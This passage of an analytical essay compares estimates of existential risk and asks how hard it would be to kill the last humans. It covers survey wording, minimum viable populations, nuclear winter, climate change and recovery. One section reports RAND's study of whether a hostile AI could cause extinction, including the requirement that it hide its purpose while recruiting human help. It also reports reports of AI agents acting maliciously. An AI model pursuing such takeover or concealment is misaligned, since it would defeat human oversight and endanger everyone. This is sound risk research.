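The two groups nearly agree on the second question, which used a wider definition but also a window about thirteen times as long. A rough calculation helps to separate the effects of these two changes. If the sceptics spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100. The longer window would then account for a factor of 13 in the rise from 0.12% to 30%, and the wider set of outcomes for the remaining factor of 19.

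That probably overstates the effect of the definition. The sceptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, so they may well have put most of the danger after that. If so, a smaller share of their 30% would fall before 2100, and the longer window would explain more of the difference. For the worried group, whose median date was 2045, changing both the definition and the window only doubled the estimate.

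We can therefore infer little about the danger this century from the near-agreement. Someone deciding what to fund in the next few decades still faces two groups whose estimates differ by a factor of more than 150, at least for extinction and unrecoverable collapse.

### One person, three questions

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems with human feedback, avoided this problem in 2023 by answering several versions of the question himself. He gave these probabilities:

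| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build, 7% from later systems that AI builds |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths for other reasons, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

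By "powerful AI", Christiano meant AI that makes human labour obsolete.

Christiano gives similar probabilities for AI takeover (22%) and mass death (20%), but they describe largely different futures. The probability that both happen is only 11%. In his view, half of all AI takeovers would leave most people alive, and almost half of the mass deaths would happen without a takeover.

The 46% is more than twice the chance of mass death, mainly because it includes takeovers that spare most people and failures such as dystopia. It also depends on a value judgement, since Christiano counts every takeover as irreversible damage even though he writes that a takeover might not be an objectively terrible future. Counting a quarter of takeovers as good outcomes would lower the total to about 40%.

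None of the three answers gives the probability of extinction. "Most humans" could mean 60% of people or everyone, though Christiano labels the 9% as extinction when he adds up the 46%.

### Surveys with "or" in the question

In February 2026, the organisers of a private summit on existential risk asked the leaders and researchers attending to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose any real influence over the future. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full set ranged from 5% to 95%.

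The "or" between extinction and disempowerment makes the result hard to place under any definition. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment much more likely, but doubted that disempowerment would necessarily make the future bad. Another did not count humanity as disempowered if human preferences still shaped the future, even one without humans like those alive today. These two respondents could expect the same future and still give different answers.

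The survey's 25% covers a shorter period and a different outcome than Ord's 17%, and most of its respondents had already decided that these dangers were worth devoting their careers to. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that existential risk has risen since Ord's estimate.

A small change in wording can also move estimates, even if it barely changes the definition. In a survey of machine-learning researchers published in 2017, one group gave a 50% chance, on average, that by 2061 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group, asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, gave a 50% chance by 2138. An AI that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first.

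That experiment tested only dates, but the researchers in the same survey also gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. extinction)". Their views on that were probably no firmer than their views on dates. Another survey, published in 2016, used the words "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" and got an average of 18%. The different wording in brackets may explain part of the gap, but the surveys also had different respondents, so nobody can tell how much.

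### Are the numbers too soft to compare?

James Fodor replied to Ord in 2020 with far lower estimates, which Aird also records. He put existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 0.05% and extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. Replacing Ord's figures for these two risks with Fodor's would cut Ord's total from 16.7% to about 3.4%, and nearly all of what remained would come from "unforeseen" and "other" risks. AI would then rank below nuclear war and climate change.

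Fodor gets the AI figure by multiplying four probabilities. The first is a 50% chance that AI able to outperform people at almost everything arrives within a century. Such an AI then has a 10% chance of gaining the power to dominate humanity, a 10% chance of having a reason to, and a 10% chance of either causing extinction or keeping control permanently in a way that greatly reduces humanity's potential.

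Fodor's first step matches Ord's, so they disagree only about what happens after such AI exists. Ord gives a 20% chance of catastrophe then, and Fodor gives 0.1%. Fodor argues that political power depends on loyalty and cooperation as well as intelligence, and that an AI need not relentlessly maximise a goal. He also doubts that an AI in control would keep the same aims for ever. This last argument depends on the definition, because a takeover is less likely to be an existential catastrophe if the AI might change its mind and give people their freedom back. Fodor accepts that such a change would make no difference if everyone were already dead.

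This method lets readers see exactly where they disagree, but multiplying three guesses of "unlikely", each set at 10%, almost automatically produces a very small number. If each were 50%, the answer would be about 6%, not far from Ord's.

Fodor says Ord's estimate of pandemic risk is roughly 10,000 times larger than his own, but Fodor estimated the risk of extinction, while Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe. If only a tenth of Ord's pandemic risk were a risk of extinction, the difference in definition would account for a factor of 10. That would leave a factor of roughly 1,000, so Fodor and Ord also disagree about how dangerous pathogens are.

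Fodor adds that nobody should take his figures very seriously, and the other forecasters are hardly more confident. Christiano says his answers can move between 33% and 66% from one day to the next. Ord says each of his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and Aird suspects even this is too precise. Many forecasters have also read one another's estimates, so their agreement is weak evidence.

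There is good reason not to compare totals from different people. The experts in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey put the total chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%, higher than Ord's figure for the much broader category of existential catastrophe. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of near-extinction by the same date at 1%. These estimates differ by a factor of 19 under almost the same definition, while changing *s* and *r* in Ord's table changed the total by a factor of about 9.

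Comparing one person's answers to different questions is safer, because a general tendency towards gloom or optimism affects all of them. Narrowing the definition from "extinction or permanent disempowerment" to extinction alone can never raise the probability, however rough the estimates are. The size of any drop is a matter of judgement, and in Ord's case it depends most on whether an AI that took control would kill everyone.

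## How hard is it to kill the last humans?

Killing everyone is much harder than killing almost everyone. A disaster that killed 99.99% of the world's eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. One that killed 99.9999% would leave 8,000, still above the forecasting tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000. Neither disaster would count as a catastrophe under an extinction-only definition, so a hazard's rank under that definition depends largely on whether the last few hundred thousand people would survive.

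As Sienicki and Sienicki argue, anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, biological survival and adaptation would all fail. People live far apart and in very different conditions, so something that kills one group may not kill another.

### How few people could restart the species

A minimum viable population is the smallest group that is likely to last for a given time. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* uses a typical definition, a 99% chance of lasting 100 years. Smaller groups are more exposed to bad luck, such as a failed harvest or a generation with very few girls. They also become inbred, which makes inherited disorders more common.

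Conservation biologists usually state the genetic minimum as an "effective" population size, which measures how fast a population loses genetic diversity. It is normally well below the headcount, because some individuals have many offspring and others have none. According to *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, Franklin proposed in 1980 that a species needs an effective size of 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep its ability to adapt. Other biologists later proposed doubling both numbers. Estimates of the long-term minimum once reached 5,000, but *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size* reports that they have mostly settled between 500 and 1,000.

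Several estimates of the minimum viable human population come from research on space settlement. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* cites simulations in which a founding group of more than 98 people could survive for many generations, but the simulations did not consider whether so few people could do all the necessary work. At the high end, *Mars Colonization* cites a minimum of 5,000 for a lasting colony. Survivors on Earth would have air and soil, so the lower estimates probably apply better to them.

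A group below the minimum may still survive. Today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their numbers grew despite higher rates of several inherited diseases.

This example comes from Luisa Rodriguez, who in 2020 wrote one of the few detailed analyses of whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction. She estimates that humanity would need at least 100 to 1,000 survivors, with a reasonable balance of the sexes, to avoid dying out.

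Even if the total number of survivors far exceeded that number, they might not form a viable group. Rodriguez imagines 800,000 people split into 80,000 bands of ten. If they were spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. With only 8,000 survivors, the area would be a hundred times larger, roughly the size of Great Britain. Mountains and oceans would separate many bands, and others might avoid strangers for fear of disease or violence. Rodriguez doubts that thousands of bands would all stay apart for a generation. Survivors would tend to meet at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, and larger groups could share the work.

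### What protects the last groups

Distance is probably the most important protection, because disasters rarely affect every region equally. In models of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, temperatures fall by 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but only 5–10°C in the Southern. Rodriguez thinks farming could continue in New Zealand and Australia, and possibly in parts of South America and central Africa. The sea also separates islands from epidemics and fighting elsewhere.

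Survivors could also eat many kinds of food. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez points out that people on coasts could fish and gather seaweed even if their crops failed. Tropical seas would not freeze. Between one and two billion people already live from subsistence farming, so knowledge of how to grow food without industry is widespread.

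Most people in rich countries lack that knowledge, and explorers have died without it. The hundred or so men of the Franklin expedition, for example, died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for generations, because they did not know how to hunt there. Rodriguez replies that survivors of a modern collapse would have knives, lighters, fishing rods and books. She checked a popular survival handbook and found in it most of the techniques that might have saved lost explorers.

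They would also have time to learn, because a disaster that kills people quickly leaves much of their food behind. Four billion survivors would exhaust the world's supplies within about a year. For 800,000 survivors, even the scarcest supplies would in theory last 50 years, although much of the food would spoil long before then. Shelters and private stockpiles would help a few more people through the worst period. About 3.7 million Americans call themselves "preppers", and if only 1% of them survived, 37,000 people would still be alive.

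### Rodriguez's three cases

Rodriguez asked whether each of three disasters would lead to extinction within about a generation, assuming that it did bring down civilisation.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in a severe pandemic | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90%, as in a nuclear war | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
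| 99.99%, as in a war with nuclear and biological weapons | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, which makes the tournament's threshold look reasonable.

Her case rests partly on a calculation. If there are *n* separate groups and each has a probability *p* of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is *pⁿ*. Suppose 800,000 survivors live in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 90% chance of dying out. The chance of extinction is about 1 in 5,000. If each group's chance of dying out is 99%, the chance of extinction rises to 45%. If the survivors instead live in 800 groups of 1,000, each still with a 99% chance of dying out, it falls to about 1 in 3,000.

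The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez warns that it underestimates the risk if they are not. A small change to the formula shows by how much. Let *q* be the probability of something that kills every group at once:

P(extinction) = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *pⁿ*

If 80 groups each have an independent 90% chance of dying out, the chance that they all do is about 1 in 5,000. If there is also a 5% chance (*q*) that a single threat kills every group, the chance of extinction rises to just over 5%, and doubling the number of groups would make almost no difference. Scattering protects people very well against droughts, local epidemics and feuds, but not against a threat that all the groups share.

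Survivors in the third case would be closer to extinction than Rodriguez's verdict suggests. She expects natural shocks to cut their number from 800,000 to tens of thousands over the following decades, which is about the population at which she thinks extinction becomes more likely than not. This is compatible with her verdict, because people who had survived for decades would have learned to feed themselves, but one more widespread setback could kill them all.

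Readers criticised the analysis from both sides. One thought it too gloomy about a pandemic that kills half of humanity, because the survivors would have twice as much good farmland and fuel per person. Food production per head did not collapse after the Black Death. Rodriguez had listed David Denkenberger, who directs a group that studies how to feed people after disasters, among the experts who do not expect extinction even after extreme cooling, but he replied that he still considered the probability not negligible. Rodriguez herself described the research as brief, with one to ten hours spent on most questions.

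### What could defeat these protections

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the main proposed causes of extinction one by one and gives examples of several ways a hazard might wipe out the last surviving groups.

A catastrophe could kill the last humans by reaching everywhere. Some physicists have considered whether a particle collider could destroy the planet, which nobody would survive, however remote their home. But nature produces far more energetic collisions all the time without harm, and published estimates of the probability for one collider range from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100,000. An asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one linked to the extinction of the dinosaurs, would also affect the whole world, though some researchers think a few human populations would survive.

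**A catastrophe could kill the last humans by outlasting their food stores.** Rodriguez expects severe cooling after a nuclear war or an asteroid impact to last one to ten years, which some groups could survive on stored food and fish. The volcanic episodes behind several mass extinctions lasted hundreds of thousands of years, but they occur only about once every 20 to 30 million years.

A second disaster might kill the survivors of the first. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck after huge eruptions had already put life under stress, and a civilisation recovering from nuclear war might be unable to deflect an asteroid. But two unrelated disasters are unlikely to come close together. Even if very large volcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years on average, one of the higher estimates of their frequency, the chance of one in any given decade is about 1 in 1,700. The greater danger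 is that one disaster causes the next, for example if a pandemic led to a war.

Distance protects survivors much less against an enemy that can travel, search and try again. One reader of Rodriguez's analysis thought that most of the extinction risk from war would come from future conflicts with far larger arsenals and weapons that hunt for survivors. With present arsenals, an attacker would run out of weapons long before targeting every small group.

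ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that extinction is "a very high bar", even for several disasters combined. Nuclear war seems unlikely to cause extinction directly, and a direct path from pollution or soil erosion looks implausible. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could cause it alone. An engineered pathogen is harder to rule out, and the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction is a loss of control over systems more capable than people. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks technologies that don't exist yet could plausibly be the greatest direct risk.

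### RAND's test of AI

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied whether a hostile AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and dispersed.

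They considered three means:

- **Nuclear weapons:** even all the warheads in the world would probably leave survivors.
- **Pathogens:** the team judged an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle would be the communities that cut themselves off once they saw the danger.
- **Climate change:** ordinary warming would leave some places habitable. Deliberate production of much stronger greenhouse gases might not.

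The team concluded that causing extinction would be immensely difficult but not impossible, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control the physical systems involved, get human help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer stresses the last requirement because the AI would have to keep acting against people who survived the initial disaster.

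These requirements are demanding for an AI that starts out under human control. In the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, an online reply to the study, one writer points out that an AI that already controlled humanity would face no deadline. It could try as often as necessary and would no longer need to hide. This is a good point, but the hard part would then be gaining control. Whether such an AI would want to kill everyone is a separate question.

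As of early 2026, the International AI Safety Report judged that existing AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that judgement alongside more recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. RAND's four requirements do not depend on what current systems can do, so they remain a useful checklist as AI improves.

### What the survival record rules out

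Humans have survived a very long series of natural hazards such as eruptions, impacts, droughts and diseases, which would be very unlikely if the natural risk of extinction were high.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned this into a calculation. If the annual extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for *t* years is:

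P(survival) = e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 87,000 a year, our species would have had only about a 10% chance of lasting that long, so the true risk is probably lower. A risk of 1 in 14,000 a year is practically ruled out, because the chance would have been about one in a million. The genus *Homo* has lasted about two million years. If that longer record counts, the natural risk is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century.

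These figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be much smaller. They cover all natural hazards combined, including any that scientists have not discovered.

### Could the record be misleading?

Only survivors can look back at their own history. If a species needs a long time to develop science, every species that gets as far as studying its past will find a long record of survival, however dangerous its world was. This observer selection effect could make a very lucky species think it had been safe.

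Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much difference this selection effect could make. In their simplest model, where the ability to do science arises by chance at a constant rate, it raises their upper limits by less than a factor of two. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually early, before something killed them, and so would look back on a short record. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science after a million, the rare species that developed science would typically have taken only about 1,000 years.

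The bound fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop, such as exactly 200,000 years, because every species that studied its past would then find at least that long a record, whatever the danger. The researchers consider this implausible, because chance affects nearly all biological and cultural change. Evidence of art and advanced tools in Africa suggests that development could have gone faster, since it goes back as far as 164,000 years, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

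Other evidence supports a low natural extinction risk. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and typical extinction rates for mammals are below the upper limits estimated from our own species' record. Even on a generous count, mass extinctions have happened only about once every 30 million years.

### Why the record says little about new technologies

The bound applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, and the same calculation for that period rules out, with the same modest confidence, only annual risks above about 1 in 35. A risk that high would make extinction within a century very likely, so our survival so far is hardly reassuring. The record is even shorter for dangerous AI or engineered pathogens.

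Modern conditions can also make an old hazard worse, as when air travel carries a natural disease to places it would never have reached before. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, Baum argues that the bound ignores how natural threats might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. The record is still a useful starting point. Anyone who thinks natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as our ancestors' record allows.

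Even the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 is equivalent to about 1 in 20,000 a year, roughly four times the upper limit of 1 in 87,000 for all natural hazards combined. If that forecast is even roughly right, new technology is a greater extinction threat than natural hazards.

### Why intent and self-replication matter so much

If a disaster left 800,000 people alive, reducing that number to 1,000 would require killing about 799 in every 800 of them. They would have survived because they lived far from the danger, had immunity, or had food and shelter, so a second disaster of the same kind would probably kill a smaller share of them than the first killed of the original population.

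Most physical hazards can't follow survivors to remote places. A nuclear bomb does its damage where it explodes, and the cold after a nuclear war eventually lifts. An engineered pathogen can spread to places where nobody released it, and a hostile AI can find out who has survived and change its methods. A ranking by extinction risk alone therefore gives more weight to engineered pathogens and AI, and less to nuclear war and most natural disasters, than a ranking by deaths does.

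Self-replication alone may not be enough to kill everyone, however. A disease that passes only between people tends to die out once they are few and isolated. To cause extinction, it would have to spread some other way, persist in the environment, or have someone who kept spreading it. A threat that acts with intent may also leave survivors. In the tournament, some forecasters argued that an AI would have little reason to spend the large amount of resources needed to kill the millions of people who live in very remote places.

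The superforecasters' medians, as Hadshar reports them, fit this pattern only partly. AI has the highest conditional extinction probability, and engineered pathogens (about 1.3%) are well above natural ones (0.2%). But engineered pathogens are slightly below nuclear weapons, and asteroids and similar natural hazards rank second to AI, even though they have no intent and don't replicate themselves. A large enough impact could still kill the last humans because it can alter conditions over the whole planet.

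### Slow decline after a disaster

All of this concerns deaths within a few decades of the disaster. Rodriguez deliberately left out slower routes to extinction, in which survivors live on for centuries without recovering until something else kills them. Her low estimates therefore do not show that a collapse would be safe in the long run, and they are not enough to decide how nuclear war should rank as an extinction risk.

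In the 2021 interview, she argued that slow extinction is also unlikely. She expected recovery to take a couple of thousand years at most, and humanity's record suggests that natural hazards would probably not kill off the survivors in that time. At the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year, the risk over 2,000 years is about 2.3%, slightly more than the 1.9% chance of extinction that the superforecasters' medians imply after a nuclear catastrophe. At the limit of 1 in 870,000, it is only 0.2%.

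Both limits assume that the survivors would face much the same dangers as their ancestors, which may be too optimistic. They might inherit a damaged climate, and Denkenberger suggested that starving people could hunt useful animals to extinction. Small groups can also lose skills, and Rodriguez mentioned Polynesian islanders who forgot how to build boats and could no longer leave. She also worried that civilisation might recover and collapse so many times that a natural disaster would eventually kill everyone who was left.

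A partial recovery could also be dangerous. One reader of her 2020 analysis suggested that some groups might regain the ability to use weapons of mass destruction before anyone had restored treaties, a balance of power or local law. A milder collapse could be riskier in this respect, because more weapons would still work.

Researchers have begun to study what determines whether the survivors of a disaster recover or die out, but there is far less evidence on this than on the initial disasters. The tournament could not fill the gap, because its extinction questions only covered extinction by 2100. If a nuclear war in 2050 caused humanity to die out in 2500, the forecasters' estimates of extinction from nuclear war would not include it.

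## Do nuclear winter and climate change rank higher when collapse counts?

A nuclear winter could starve billions and still leave more than enough survivors to continue the species, so nuclear war ranks near the top when collapse counts. Climate change is harder to place because most of its harm builds up over decades and much of it may come through other disasters. If the ranking counts lost potential, the position of both hazards depends mainly on whether a collapsed civilisation would rebuild.

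### From burning cities to failed harvests

The heat and blast of a nuclear weapon start fires across a city. If there is enough to burn and the wind is light, the fires can merge into a firestorm, and its rising column of hot air carries smoke upwards. Smoke in the lower atmosphere settles or washes out fairly quickly. In the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 kilometres up near the poles and 16 or 17 in the tropics, smoke can stay for years and spread much farther. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, gives this as the reason research concentrates on smoke that reaches the stratosphere.

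Soot also absorbs sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and lifts the soot further. This happened on a small scale in 2017 with smoke from wildfires in British Columbia. According to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, the smoke rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres within two months, and satellites could still detect it after eight months.

A layer of soot reduces the sunlight that reaches the ground. The land cools and rainfall declines, so crops ripen late or fail. Countries that normally export food keep it for themselves, and people can starve thousands of kilometres from the nearest explosion.

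In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the size of this famine, in work that ÓhÉigeartaigh discusses. They simulated the climate after six hypothetical wars, used the results to model crops and fisheries, and calculated how much food each country would have in the second year, once its stores had run out. The table shows how many people would have no food by the end of that year. A teragram (Tg) is a million tonnes.

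| Soot in the stratosphere | War | Direct deaths | People without food | Share of world population in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | India–Pakistan, 100 weapons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 Tg | India–Pakistan, 250 weapons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 Tg | India–Pakistan, 250 larger weapons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 Tg | India–Pakistan, 250 still larger weapons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
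| 47 Tg | India–Pakistan, 500 weapons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 Tg | United States and allies–Russia, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

In the smallest war, cropland cools by up to 1.5°C and the main crops yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years. That would be the biggest drop since records began in 1961. In the largest, cropland cools by almost 15°C and calories from crops fall by about 90%.

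Which of these wars count as catastrophes depends on the threshold. All six pass Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of 10 million deaths. The smallest would kill well under 10% of humanity, and only the three largest pass the 25% threshold in *Climate Endgame*. None would come close to causing extinction, because more than a billion people would still have food even after the largest war.

### Would enough soot reach the stratosphere?

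*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two studies of whether a nuclear war between the two countries would cause a global nuclear winter. Mills and colleagues, from universities and a civilian research centre, found in 2014 that it would, while Reisner and colleagues, from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, found in 2018 that it would not. The teams made different assumptions about the kind of fire that would follow and how much soot it would produce.

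Xia's co-author Alan Robock and other critics argued that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel in its city, used too strong a wind, covered too short a time, and left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner's team ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel and pointed out that their wind was light enough for a firestorm. They agreed that the effect of condensation needed more study.

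That objection is probably the most damaging. In *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, Tarshish and Romps (2022) found that dry plumes are not hot enough to reach the stratosphere, but that plumes can reach it with the extra heat from condensation. A relative humidity of about 50% seems to be enough, and most of the world has that for most of the year. A dry simulation is therefore weak evidence against nuclear winter. But moist air also produces rain, which may wash soot out of the rising plume, and the National Academies committee lists this washout among the major unknowns.

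Hiroshima provides a little direct evidence. Hindustan Times' *‘Cloud gone’* (2026) reports that a bomber's flight log helped scientists work out that smoke from the city rose more than 11 kilometres. This does not show that the smoke reached the stratosphere, which begins several kilometres higher over southern Japan in August. The smoke might still have risen further in sunlight, as the Canadian wildfire smoke did.

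Scientists mostly agree that a large amount of soot at that height would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether it would get there. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) finds that university and civilian scientists have long tended to warn of severe cooling, while weapons-laboratory scientists have tended to doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests play a part, because threatening a first strike makes less sense if the smoke would ruin the attacker's own harvests, but accepts that the other side was never politically neutral either. These motives don't show who is right, but they are a reason to check both sides' assumptions about fuel and rain.

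The National Academies review did not settle the dispute. Its committee did no modelling and did not estimate death tolls. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities burn and how people respond to shortages. The committee also thought many earlier studies had assumed wars that were too large. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in Xia's largest, partly because the committee assumed that countries would hold back half their stockpiles.

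The committee stressed that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. A simple formula for the first few steps shows why this matters:

Soot in the stratosphere = fuel burned × soot per tonne of fuel × share that reaches the stratosphere

If each of the three factors were half as large as Xia's team assumed, the soot from their largest war would fall from 150 Tg to about 19 Tg. The number of people without food would then fall from 5.3 billion to about a billion, still above the 10% threshold. If each factor were a quarter as large, only 2.3 Tg would reach the stratosphere, less than in the smallest scenario. Luisa Rodriguez estimated that a war between the United States and Russia would produce 30 Tg, which is still enough to starve more than a billion people on the same assumptions.

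Nuclear war therefore still ranks high under the collapse-based definition even if the soot estimates are several times too high, but it may not if they are fifty times too high. A United Nations panel is due to report on the question in 2027. According to CISAC's summary of an October lecture, *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), Brian Toon, another of Xia's co-authors, complained that no US agency had started the research the National Academies recommended.

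### The same cooling could kill billions or far fewer

The estimates of deaths depend on people's behaviour as much as on soot. Xia's team assumed that international food trade would stop and that people would eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. Under those assumptions, 2.5 billion people would have no food after the 47 Tg war. But the team also calculated that everyone would have enough food after the same war if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally around the world.

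Nobody expects sharing on that scale during a famine, especially by countries at war. Still, the calculation shows that most deaths in the regional wars would come from how people distribute food. In the 150 Tg war, even perfect sharing could not feed everyone.

The model also leaves out some ways to adapt. Farmers could switch to crops that tolerate cold or move to warmer land. Factories could make food without farming, and *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) concludes that the United States could probably build enough of them before its food reserves ran out. That conclusion depends on working factories and supply chains, which a country under nuclear attack might not have.

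Other omissions make the estimates too optimistic. Xia's team did not model shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination of farmland, or crop damage from extra ultraviolet light. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could set off failures in water, power, trade and finance far from the explosions. Such failures could bring down industrial society in countries with enough food. That would count as a collapse even if fewer than 10% of people died.

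### How much warming, and how many deaths?

The outlook for warming has become less extreme since the early 2010s. In late 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected warming of about 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, or 2.3–2.5°C if countries kept their pledges. Ord points out that many of the direst predictions rest on an emissions path called RCP 8.5, which the world is clearly not following.

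How hot it gets also depends on climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. A doubling would cause about 1.2°C of warming if nothing else changed, but water vapour and clouds add to this. For forty years, scientists thought sensitivity probably lay between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has now narrowed this probable range to 2.5–4°C, with a 95% chance that the value is below 5°C.

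If *S* is the sensitivity and *C* is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, then:

Eventual warming ≈ *S* × log₂(*C* / 280)

The concentration of carbon dioxide before industrialisation was about 280 parts per million. Climate sensitivity is the warming caused by each doubling of that concentration. A sensitivity of 3°C leads to 3°C of warming at 560 parts per million and 6°C at 1,120, while a sensitivity of 5°C leads to 5°C and 10°C. The most extreme warming requires both high emissions and high sensitivity, and both now look less likely. It remains possible because warming could release carbon from forests and thawing soils, on top of human emissions.

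Climate change kills people through heat, failed harvests, floods, storms and disease. The economist Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that it would cause 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if the world warmed by about 4°C, which is hotter than current projections. That is about eight times Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold but only about 1% of humanity, and the deaths would be spread over eighty years.

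A time limit can exclude climate change almost by itself. If warming killed a quarter of humanity at a steady rate over fifty years, no five-year period would reach the forecasting tournament's 10% threshold. The same disaster would count under *Climate Endgame*, which allows the deaths to happen over decades.

### The argument over *Climate Endgame*

Estimates like Bressler's mostly extrapolate from harms that researchers can already measure. *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues, argues that a collapse would more likely come from harms that are harder to measure. Harvests might fail in several exporting countries at once, for example, and the shortages might lead to mass migration, state failure and war.

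Kemp and colleagues complain that few people have tried to find out how likely this is, though they do not say that it is likely. They argue that climate research has paid too much attention to warming of 2°C or less, and too little to warming of 3°C or more relative to its probability. They estimate that by 2070, two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with about 30 million today, mostly in the Sahara and around the Persian Gulf.

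That estimate assumes high emissions and fast population growth. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie objected in a published reply that scientists already rely too heavily on extreme scenarios, many of which are no longer plausible. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic outcomes remain possible and neglected.

Both sides may be right, because they are partly talking about different research. Many studies calculate the effects of implausibly high emissions, while few examine how a society might break down at 3°C. The second kind would do more to show where climate change ranks when collapse counts, and without it there is no good estimate of the probability that climate change causes a collapse. The direct harms alone suggest that climate change ranks well below nuclear war.

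### Would a collapsed civilisation rebuild?

Some writers use "recovery" to mean that industry returns, and others to mean that people regain today's technology. Under a potential-based definition, survivors recover only if they regain a good chance of the future that humanity would otherwise have had. Industry is probably necessary for that but may not be sufficient.

Optimism about recovery rests mostly on what survivors would inherit. In *The Precipice*, Ord notes that civilisation arose independently at least seven times. Survivors of a collapse would start with tame animals, improved crops, books and the remains of machines. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill also considers recovery very likely. Most of the world industrialised less than two hundred years after Britain did, which suggests that farming societies can industrialise quickly when the knowledge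 exists.

The history of industry is another reason to be less confident that survivors could rebuild it. Farming began independently in several places, but the industrial revolution began only once, and others then copied it. It may have needed an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages and political conditions. Survivors would know that industry was possible, which the first inventors did not, but they could make little use of a book about steam engines if everyone was needed to grow food.

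Bostrom's worry about used-up resources applies much more to fuel than to metal. Ord points out that it is easier to reforge iron from old railings than to smelt it from ore, and cities contain enormous amounts of refined steel, copper and aluminium. He thinks survivors could also get coal from abandoned mines more easily than people did in the eighteenth century. MacAskill is more concerned about coal, because burning the most accessible deposits would leave less for a second industrial revolution. He counts this as a reason to leave them in the ground. Charcoal and water power could replace some of the coal, but nobody has industrialised a whole society with them.

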